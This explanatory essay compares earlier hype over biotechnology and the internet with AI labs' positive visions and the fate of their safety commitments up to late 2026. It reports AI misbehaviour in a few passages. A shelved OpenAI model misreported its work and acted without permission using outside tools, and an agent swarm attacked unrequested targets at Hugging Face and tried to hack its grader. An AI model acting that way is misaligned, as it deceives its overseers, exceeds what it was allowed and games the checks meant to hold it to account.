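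On March 14, 2000, President Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that raw data on the human genome should be freely available. An index of biotechnology shares fell by more than a tenth that day because investors feared companies would be unable to own the genes they had expected to sell. This is a much clearer test of whether words affect investment than an essay published near a funding round, although investors were reacting to a hint about policy rather than a vision.

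### The genome and the "myth" of a revolution

In June 2000, scientists presented a draft of the human genome, the full set of human DNA, at the White House. President Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, diseases. He hoped that his audience's grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation of stars, a hope similar to Strauss's about famine. Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, expected genetic diagnosis of diseases in about 10 years, the first treatments perhaps five years after that, and a complete transformation of medical therapy in 15 or 20 years.

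Common diseases turned out to be harder than he expected. Hundreds of genetic variants affect a person's risk of heart disease, most of them only slightly. In 2010 researchers in Boston combined 101 variants into a score for about 19,000 women and found that it did not improve predictions of who would develop heart disease. Asking about the women's parents' history of heart disease worked better than the score.

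Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin had already disputed the larger promise in 2004. In an abstract reprinted in GMWatch's *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2004), they argued that several measures of output had not kept pace with spending on drug research, and that biotechnology was spreading slowly and step by step, as most technologies do. BioEdge's *Is the biotech revolution a myth?* gives their main comparison, that spending had risen tenfold while the number of new drugs stayed about the same. They blamed the optimism partly on innovators' need for money, since nobody would invest in a new company without expecting a good return within a definite time.

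They were right that politicians and consultants had expected too much too soon. But the comparison doesn't show that biotechnology had failed, because the decline in productivity was much older. Jack Scannell, who studies the economics of drug research, found that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. The decline began two decades before scientists first spliced genes, and without biotechnology it might have been worse. The trend improved modestly after 2010.

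A count of drugs also gives a minor variation on an old pill the same weight as a cure. *Disappointing biotech* tried to correct for this by judging how much each drug helped patients. It classed only 15 of 61 biotechnology treatments approved in Europe between 1995 and 2003 as real advances. Whether that is disappointing depends on what share of conventional drugs would pass the same test, and many conventional drugs are also minor variations.

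BioPharm International's *Biopharmaceuticals approval trends 2005* gives a more favourable picture. It reports that about 165 biotechnology drugs had reached the American or European market, making up roughly one in four new drugs. The biotechnology revolution looked much more real after 50 years than it had after 30, when it looked like a myth. By 2023 the world's best-selling medicine was Keytruda, a cancer treatment that uses an engineered antibody.

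### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy gives patients working copies of a gene, or repairs a faulty one. Researchers at the NIH ran the first authorised trial in 1990, and hundreds more trials soon followed. In 1995 an expert panel told the NIH that nobody had yet proved any of these treatments worked. The panel accused researchers and their sponsors of overselling their results.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. He didn't expect to benefit from the trial, which tested the safety of a treatment for babies with the fatal form. On September 13, doctors infused him with a modified cold virus carrying the missing gene, and his immune system reacted so severely that he died four days later.

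Investigators found that his ammonia level had been above the trial's limit, and that the consent form hadn't mentioned monkeys that died after receiving similar viruses. James Wilson, who headed the university's gene-therapy institute, had founded a company that stood to gain from the research. When the NIH asked about other trials using this type of virus, researchers disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported on time.

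Fredrickson writes in his memoir that an NIH director tried in 1996 to abolish the committee that reviewed such trials in public. Keeping the committee strong might not have saved Gelsinger, because it had approved his trial in 1995. After his death, regulators stopped the University of Pennsylvania's gene-therapy trials, and investors turned away from the field.

French doctors reported the first clear success of gene therapy in 2000, in children born without working immune systems. But the inserted gene later caused leukaemia in several of them. Prescrire International's *Needs oriented research at a standstill* (2005) said gene therapy was unlikely to improve the supply of important new medicines in the next few years, which proved more accurate than most of the hopeful forecasts.

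American regulators approved Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, in December 2017 and Zolgensma, for a muscle-wasting disease that kills babies, in 2019. Zolgensma uses a safer type of virus that Wilson's laboratory identified after Gelsinger's death. In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which edits patients' own cells to treat sickle-cell disease. These treatments can transform lives, but they cost between about $850,000 and more than $2 million each in the United States, and most are for rare diseases. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby who had a disorder closely related to Gelsinger's with a gene-editing drug that they had designed in about six months for him alone.

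### Promised dates and actual dates

| Promise | When made | Date promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human insulin from bacteria | 1977 | None, but soon | On sale after approval in 1982 |
| Corn and wheat that need no fertiliser | 1977 | None | Not on sale |
| Trials of pig organs in people | Early 1990s | 1996 | First formal trial of gene-edited kidneys in 2025 |
| Genetic diagnosis of diseases | 2000 | About 2010 | Good for many rare diseases, poor for common ones |
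| Treatments based on the genome | 2000 | About 2015 | Several, mainly for cancers and rare diseases |
| Complete transformation of therapy | 2000 | 2015 to 2020 | Not by 2020 |

Scientists did best when they already understood the problem. Doctors had used insulin since the 1920s and knew exactly which protein their patients lacked, so Genentech and Lilly only had to find a new way to make it. The genome gave researchers a list of genes, but for most common diseases they still had to discover what the genes did, and then find and test a drug. Even if the Asilomar rules delayed research by Walters's full three years, the wait for pig organs was almost ten times as long, mostly because of biology.

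AI labs today resemble Genentech in 1980 more than the scientists of 1974. They promise cures while they raise money and argue about regulation, and any drug their models design will still need trials in patients. But Genentech went public with no product on sale, while Anthropic had billions in quarterly revenue, so Anthropic's investors had much more than a promise to judge. The NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for most of the research, whereas AI labs raise their money privately, so no agency can discipline them by withholding grants. By 1977 biologists also had good reasons to think they had overestimated the risks of gene splicing, whereas the evidence of danger from AI has grown, and models have already broken into other companies' systems.

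## What happened to the promises of the early internet?

The 1990s writers who promised a new civilisation online were right that the internet would spread very fast, but mostly wrong about how it would affect governments. American law moved towards private control and few rules, as they wanted, though judges, lobbyists and officials had their own reasons for changing it. The most costly promise was a false figure for the growth of internet traffic, which helped telecoms companies raise money for far more cable than anyone needed at the time.

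### Three visions and their backers

The Progress & Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank, described its purpose as "creating a positive vision of the future". In August 1994 it published the manifesto *Cyberspace and the American Dream*, better known by its subtitle, "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994). Its named authors were the technology investor Esther Dyson, the writer George Gilder, the futurist Alvin Toffler and George Keyworth, once President Reagan's science adviser. They used Toffler's scheme of history, in which farming was the First Wave, industry the Second and knowledge the Third. They considered big government part of the Second Wave, so they expected it to shrink.

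The manifesto also asked Congress to replace price regulation of telephone and cable companies with antitrust law, let the two industries build a network together, and let firms write off equipment faster for tax purposes.

Several of the foundation's backers stood to gain from this. *FRAUD* (Del Torto, 1994) reposts a newsletter in which the scholar Phil Agre listed the sponsors named in an advertisement. BellSouth (a local telephone company) and a coalition of long-distance companies gave most of the support for the conference behind the document, and AT&T, Cox Enterprises and *Wired* magazine also contributed. The foundation's head had previously run the political committee of Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House in January 1995. *Cyberspace Inc and the Robber Baron Age* (Moore, 1995) cites a report that the foundation raised $611,000 in the year to March 1994 and another $1.07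 million by December, as a Republican victory became likely. It also quotes a claim that one of the foundation's staff wrote the manifesto and that the famous authors did no direct work on it.

John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) at Davos on February 8, 1996, the day President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act. Part of that law, the Communications Decency Act, made it a crime to let minors see "indecent" material online. Barlow had been asked to write something for the book *24 Hours in Cyberspace*, and he decided to "dump some tea in the virtual harbor". He told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and asked only that they leave the internet alone. He expected order to emerge online from ethics and enlightened self-interest.

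*Wired* published the most detailed forecast, "The Long Boom", in July 1997. Its cover promised "25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world", as Dunn (2022) recalls in *The end of the Long Boom*. Peter Leyden, an editor at the magazine, wrote the forecast with Peter Schwartz, who chaired the Global Business Network, which advised companies about the future. *Wired*'s owner also had an interest in optimism about technology, having tried and failed to sell its shares to the public in 1996.

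### How the predictions turned out

Schwartz and Leyden turned their article into a book with Joel Hyatt. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping out the next 20 year boom* gives the book's growth forecast. Most of the other *Wired* predictions below come from Dunn's review.

| Prediction | Author | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Government "vastly smaller", perhaps by half | Dyson and colleagues | US federal spending rose from about 20% of the economy in 1994 to about 23% in 2024 |
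| Less pressure on highways | Dyson and colleagues | Americans drove almost 40% further in 2024 than in 1994 |
| Barriers at national borders work only "for a small time" | Barlow | China's have lasted about three decades |
| Video calls catch on around 2005 | Schwartz and Leyden | About right, since Skype added them that winter |
| A chip with a billion transistors around 2010 | Schwartz and Leyden | Intel made one in 2005 |
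| Britain joins the euro in the early 2000s | Schwartz and Leyden | It never joined |
| Electric cars end the age of oil in 2008 | Schwartz and Leyden | The oil price reached a record that year |
| Growth of 4% to 6% a year for 20 years | Schwartz, Leyden and Hyatt | About 2% in the United States and nearly 4% worldwide |

The most accurate predictions extended a trend that engineers were already working to continue, such as growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Predictions about politics were the least accurate. Barlow wrote that cyberspace "is not where bodies live", but its cables, servers and employees are all in some country, and governments learned to give orders to the companies that own or employ them. Overestimating economic growth by two percentage points a year also produces a large error over time. At 4% a year, the American economy would have more than doubled in 20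 years, but it grew by only about half.

Schwartz and Leyden also listed ten things that could end the boom, including a new cold war between America and China, a Russian kleptocracy and a modern influenza epidemic. Dunn calls this part "spookily accurate". The list spread so widely on Twitter that fact-checkers investigated it, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirmed that it was genuine. The list shows that Schwartz and Leyden had thought about what could go wrong, but their forecast is hard to refute because it has ten exceptions and no probabilities.

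Leyden defended the forecast after the stock market crash. In an interview for Salon's *"The Long Boom" is back!* (2002), he said that the boom was continuing and was "just going to take longer than most people thought", but admitted that dismissing the old economy had been "really ridiculous". Altman now similarly allows that superintelligence may take longer than expected. When asked in 2004 about his declaration's optimism, Barlow replied that "we all get older and smarter", according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (2015).

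### "The Californian Ideology"

The best-known critics at the time were Barbrook and Cameron, two lecturers in London. *The Californian Ideology* argued that hippies and free-market conservatives had merged their beliefs into a faith that technology would make everybody "both hip and rich". Hippies expected an electronic public square and conservatives an electronic marketplace, and few people asked whether they could have both. Barbrook and Cameron thought the believers also ignored the racism and poverty around them in California.

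The Magna Carta credited the growth of computer networks largely to government having stayed out of the way. Barbrook and Cameron's strongest objection was that federal money had paid for almost all of the internet's first twenty years, and that amateurs had invented many of its programs without pay. They were right about the money. The National Science Foundation, a government agency, funded the internet's main American network until the end of 1994. But a network that needed public money at the start may still grow faster in private hands, as the Clinton administration was arguing by 1997.

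The critics were also promoting something, a new master's course. Richard Barbrook told Schneider (*Polemic Becomes Canon*, 2023) that they wrote the essay to attract attention to the course and were too busy setting it up to do any research in California.

### Section 230 and the courts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It began with a May 1995 ruling by a New York judge that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message about the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont. The judge reasoned that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by screening its message boards, which meant that a service that screened nothing would have been safer. Online companies wanted Congress to remove this risk, and LibelLetter's *New Federal Telecommunications Act May Eliminate Stratton Oakmont Holding* (1996) told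 media lawyers that Congress probably had.

Christopher Cox, the Republican who wrote the provision with the Democrat Ron Wyden, later recalled getting the idea from a newspaper report of the ruling. The House approved it by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995, six months before Barlow's declaration. The manifestos' influence is clearer in the provision's wording, in which Congress declared that it wanted to keep the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". That phrase would fit easily into the Magna Carta. Barlow condemned the whole Act without mentioning this clause, which would protect online speech for decades.

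Judges then made the law much more favourable to internet companies. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules that had angered Barlow, and left Section 230 in force. It relied on the First Amendment, so Barlow got most of what he wanted through American law, which he had said didn't apply in cyberspace. In November an appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected America Online over false posts that used a man's name and telephone number, even though he had complained to the company about them. Congress hadn't clearly said what should happen after such a complaint, and a narrower ruling would have forced sites to remove far more.

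Moore argues that the Magna Carta "accurately prophesied" the wider Telecommunications Act of 1996, and the two share a preference for competition over price controls. But the House had already passed bills to open up the telephone and cable markets in June 1994, two months before the manifesto. Congress also rejected the most specific request in the manifesto when it barred local telephone companies, with some exceptions, from buying the cable company in their own area. The foundation's sponsors disagreed among themselves, because BellSouth wanted to sell long-distance calls and the long-distance companies were lobbying to keep it out.

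### "The private sector must lead"

In December 1992 Vice President-elect Al Gore said the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and later hand them to industry. In July 1997 the administration said the opposite. Simon (1998), in *Present at the Creation*, calls this "an extraordinary turnabout".

The new policy was the White House's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner wrote with help from 18 agencies and many businesses. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead, and Clinton ordered every federal agency to follow it, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). Magaziner wanted no new taxes on internet commerce and as little regulation as possible, but he wanted governments to protect copyright online. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, noted that the industry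 lobbied for the same combination.

The Framework was also a vision, and said the internet "democratizes societies". Its main forecast, that online commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, was modest. Estimates for American online retail alone in 1999 ranged from $20 billion to $33 billion.

"The Long Boom" can't have persuaded Magaziner, because the Framework came out on July 1, 1997, the date Dunn gives for the article. The older manifestos may have helped make private leadership seem natural, but the administration also faced a Republican Congress with little interest in paying for a public network, and private companies were already building a network. Dyson, one of the visionaries, gained a role from the policy as the first chair of ICANN, a new private nonprofit that took over the coordination of internet names and addresses in 1998. In *Of Governments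 and Governance*, the law professor Michael Froomkin argued that Magaziner had concentrated on short-term goals and given too little attention to what commerce might do to the internet's older ways of governing itself.

Privacy was the clearest test of the policy. The Framework favored self-regulation but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if companies failed to protect people's data. In June 1998 Magaziner warned that future regulation could depend on how well companies protected data over the following months, according to Internet News' *Magaziner Addresses New Media Association* (1998).

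In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, found that 92% of commercial sites collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. Its *Privacy Online* (2000) reported that 88% disclosed something, although the second survey sampled busier sites. The commission also checked sites against four standards: sites should tell people what they collect, give them a choice about other uses, let them see and correct their data, and keep it secure. Only 20% of the sites that collected personal information met all four at least in part, compared with 42% of the most popular sites.

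The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a privacy law. In *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online*, Swindle (2000), one of the dissenters, called the commission's report "embarrassingly flawed". WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law* reported that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission wanted to give self-regulation more time, and that the commerce secretary questioned the need for new laws. Congress didn't pass the law, and the FTC's next chairman stopped asking for it in 2001.

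Congress protected children's data in 1998 when the commission asked it to, despite the belief in self-regulation. But by 2000, a general law threatened a much larger business. Internet advertising had grown from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999, and advertisers valued personal data. The vision gave companies a respectable argument for being left alone, and they had a stronger reason to make it because more money was at stake.

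### The number behind the fibre boom

In the late 1990s, executives, journalists and officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three or four months. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, found no hard data behind it. He concluded in *Internet growth* that traffic had been roughly doubling each year since early 1997.

The two rates produce very different results over three years, or 1,095 days:

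growth = 2^(number of days ÷ days needed to double)

Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by 2^10.95, or about 1,980. Doubling every year multiplies it by 2^3, or 8. A company that believed the first figure would therefore plan for almost 250 times as much traffic as one that believed the second. Estimates for the main American networks, in terabytes carried during December, show how far apart the claim and the facts became:

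| Year | Estimated traffic | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | about 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | about 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | about 3,000,000 |

These estimates are rough because most internet companies kept their traffic secret. One consulting firm thought traffic was tripling each year, but even at that rate, traffic would have grown only 27-fold in three years.

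The claim had once been true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, doubling roughly every 110 days. Growth then slowed, but people kept quoting the old rate. In a 2010 message to network engineers, Odlyzko linked the claim to two sellers of network capacity, the internet company UUNet and its owner, WorldCom. Officials repeated it on a page about the 1997 Framework that is now on the website of NIST, the government's standards agency. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so the supply of fibre couldn't possibly meet demand.

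Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. If it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, Odlyzko calculated, each of the world's 500 million internet users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could manage 28,000 at best and used them for less than an hour a day. On the link between the United States and Switzerland's academic network, capacity grew by 165% a year from 1996 to early 2001 while traffic grew by a steady 88%, contrary to the popular belief that new capacity would create its own demand.

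Chipmakers could check Moore's law against their own chips every year. The traffic figure was just as specific, but outsiders couldn't easily check it, and the companies best able to check it were using it to raise money.

Odlyzko thinks the claim "surely helped" to inflate the bubble in optical equipment makers' shares. It probably did, but nobody has measured how much. The 1996 Act had also brought new companies into the market, money was easy to raise, and engineers had learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, which multiplied each cable's capacity. The Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to accounting fraud, in the largest American bankruptcy until then. Gilder, who co-wrote the Magna Carta, had recommended Global Crossing and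 other telecoms shares in his newsletter, and he lost heavily himself.

In 2002 Leyden told Salon that, after the frenzy and the bankruptcies, a new technology leaves behind infrastructure "that anyone can leverage", as the railways did. He was right about the cables, which stayed in the ground. Creditors sold networks for a fraction of what they had cost, and the cheap capacity helped companies such as YouTube, founded in 2005, send video to millions of people. Even if traffic had kept doubling every year, it would not have reached the level promised for the end of 1999 until late 2007, and it took somewhat longer because growth slowed. Users got most of the benefit, while the investors who had paid for the cables lost much of their money.

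AI's promoters have repeated several of these promises, and Barbrook told Schneider that the Californian mixture of hippies and entrepreneurs was reappearing around AI. Zuckerberg's promise of a superintelligent agent for everyone resembles the hope in the Magna Carta that power would move from institutions to individuals, and companies are again paying for campaigns against regulation. But Amodei and Altman have asked for government oversight of the most powerful models, while Barlow told governments to stay away. Section 230 may also protect AI companies less than it protected websites, since it covers what other people post and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. Anthropic's published revenue is better evidence than a rumour about traffic, but it doesn't show how much computing power customers will want in three years. If the labs and their suppliers have overestimated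 that demand, a crash may leave less for others to use, because AI chips can become outdated within a few years, whereas fibre lasts for decades. The buildings and their power supplies would probably last longest.

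## Do positive visions make safety commitments firmer?

OpenAI and Anthropic made their best-known early safety commitments before their leaders published detailed positive visions, and Anthropic dropped the strictest part of its commitments 16 months after "Machines of Loving Grace" came out. In the autumn of 2026 both companies accepted delays for safety, citing poor test results, a hacking incident and the speed of progress. They hardly mentioned the future they had promised as a reason. Anthropic has the fullest vision of any lab and gets the best safety grades, but it had a reputation for caution before the vision came out.

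### What a vision might do for safety

Amodei's claim that the risks are all that stands between humanity and a very good future gives a lab a reason to be careful. The more good he expects from AI, the more an accident would destroy. A precaution is worth taking if

(cut in the chance of disaster) × (value of what a disaster would destroy) > cost of the precaution

A sincere positive vision could make a lab more careful than its shareholders' interests would. Suppose a delay costs a lab $5 billion and cuts the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The delay makes sense only to someone who thinks a disaster would destroy more than $5 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, so an owner who cared only about the company would refuse the delay, while someone who also counted the loss of the cures and wealth described in Amodei's essay would accept it.

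But the same vision makes waiting harder to justify, because patients would get the cures later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) starts with what AI could do for medicine and poverty and argues for building it carefully. He then gives "great benefits to AI" as one of three reasons not to pause, along with the need to keep authoritarian states from getting there first and his belief that AI can be safe. He adds, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but only he and his colleagues can know whether their belief has changed.

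Critics might also use a vision to hold its author to account, but promised cures are of little help, because Anthropic could release a dangerous model tomorrow without making any sentence in "Machines of Loving Grace" false. A reader may trust Amodei more after reading the essay without learning anything he is obliged to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds it frustrating that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential. He thinks Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

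### Four questions to ask of a commitment

A commitment is little more than talk, however sincere the person who makes it, if it is too vague to break, keeping it requires no sacrifice, outsiders can't check it, and no one can enforce it.

| Commitment or decision | Specific? | Costly? | Checkable? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would help a rival close to success, 2018 | Partly | Extremely | Partly | By OpenAI's board |
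| OpenAI would spend 20% of its computing power on alignment, 2023 | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind, 2023 | Mostly | Potentially very | Partly | By Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic's replacement for that rule, February 2026 | Less | Less | More | Slightly, under state law |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No published standard | Yes | Barely | No |
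| Anthropic admits outside evaluators, September 2026 | Partly | Somewhat | Yes | No |
| Anthropic delays training by six weeks, November 2026 | Yes | Disputed | Partly | No |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models in research, November 2026 | Mostly | A little | Partly | No |

### OpenAI's early promises

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI wanted to avoid a final race that left no time for precautions. The Charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Keeping the promise would require OpenAI to give up its business just as the technology became most valuable, and few companies have promised as much.

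People who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, so it looks like the obvious candidate for this help. In January 2026 Amodei asked readers to imagine powerful AI arriving around 2027, which is within the two years. But OpenAI could reply that it doubts those odds, that it is just as close, or that Anthropic isn't value-aligned, and outsiders couldn't prove it wrong. At the end of 2026 the two companies were still competing.

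OpenAI came closest to carrying out the clause in November 2023, after its board dismissed Altman. Reuters reported that the board approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Amodei declined. The directors made the approach for reasons other than the clause. A future board that tried to invoke the Charter could expect a staff revolt like the one that brought Altman back.

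OpenAI made its second promise in July 2023, when it formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to align superintelligence and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. It didn't publish the total or say how it would spread the 20% over the four years. The promise was also much smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI later gave its computing power as about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 2% of the 2025 figure.

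OpenAI apparently didn't keep even this pledge. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike wrote when he resigned, shortly before OpenAI disbanded the team, that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Outsiders learned this from employees who had left, too late to do anything about it.

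Altman didn't renew the pledge or promise a different share of computing power in "The Intelligence Age," which he published four months later.

### Anthropic's pause rule

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a year before "Machines of Loving Grace". The policy defined levels of danger and the safeguards each level required, much as biologists at Asilomar had matched laboratory security to the risk of each experiment. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models became more dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards. This commitment was specific enough that people could tell if Anthropic broke it, but Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and its board could change the policy.

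In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 might help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so it switched on its third level of safeguards, as it had promised. This took money and engineering time. About a week earlier, the company had made the promise easier to keep by narrowing the security standard for that level, so that it no longer had to defend against sophisticated insiders.

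In February 2026, four weeks after Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk, so outsiders can check more than before. A delay is still possible, but only if Anthropic concludes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

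Kaplan's argument is coherent. If other labs will train equally dangerous models anyway, a careful lab that stops loses its influence and may not make anyone safer. But Anthropic already had serious competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A pause rule is only needed when a company would lose a lot by stopping, and competition is the main reason it would. Anthropic removed the rule as the chance of having to obey it grew. In its favour, it announced the change publicly and gave its reasons, which OpenAI never did with its 20% pledge.

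### A cancelled model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

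Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of care than any essay, because OpenAI gave up a finished product, but it is weaker evidence of a firm commitment. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), but it had published no score that a model had to reach. If it had released the model, nobody outside the company could have shown that it had broken a commitment. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to hold the model back, since businesses won't pay for long to use an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions.

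On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use, and builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already have to write them. OpenAI wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it had not promised to write one.

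### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei had called for a slowdown earlier that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which opens with a short positive vision. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He then says that two things have changed his mind about the speed of AI development.

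One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which Amodei thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

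He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every lab, coordination between labs in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever other labs did.

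In Part 2, published on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law:

- Labs would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company.
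- Every frontier lab would give evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
- A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.
- The government could stop labs from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei's proposed federal law would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable in court for harm caused by carelessness. It would provide the enforcement that voluntary commitments lack, but it binds nobody, including Anthropic, until Congress passes it.

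He also announced two steps Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better alignment and protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

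### What do the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", put these measures into its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

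| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all office work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every model | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for every model | about 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

A 42-day training delay gains so little time because the company's other research continues. The waiting periods gain more because they apply to one model after another, but researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures all come from versions of one quantitative model, so their agreement doesn't confirm them. If they are roughly right, even the 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

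Critics differed about the 14-day wait. Lifland called it "non-negligible" and useful practice. In September, Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrected the lower speed to 85. Over six generations of models, the waits would total 84 days.

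The estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't show whether the training delay was worthwhile. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. If six weeks of work stops a hostile government from stealing the model, the delay will have helped even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it. To judge whether the delay helped, outsiders would have to know what Anthropic's staff did with the time.

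It is also unclear how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence because the shares had been volatile for days, but a large sacrifice would normally push a share price down.

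A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether anyone could tell the delay from "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and might have planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another reader answered that someone inside the company would expose a fake delay. This is plausible, especially given the embedded evaluators, but it depends on staff and evaluators speaking up.

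Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about whether a slowdown in one country can be enough. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement.

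### Do labs with fuller visions behave better?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines eight commitments that companies began making in July 2023. Most were about safety, such as commitments to test models before release and protect their weights. The eighth, to build AI that would help with society's greatest challenges, was closer to a positive vision.

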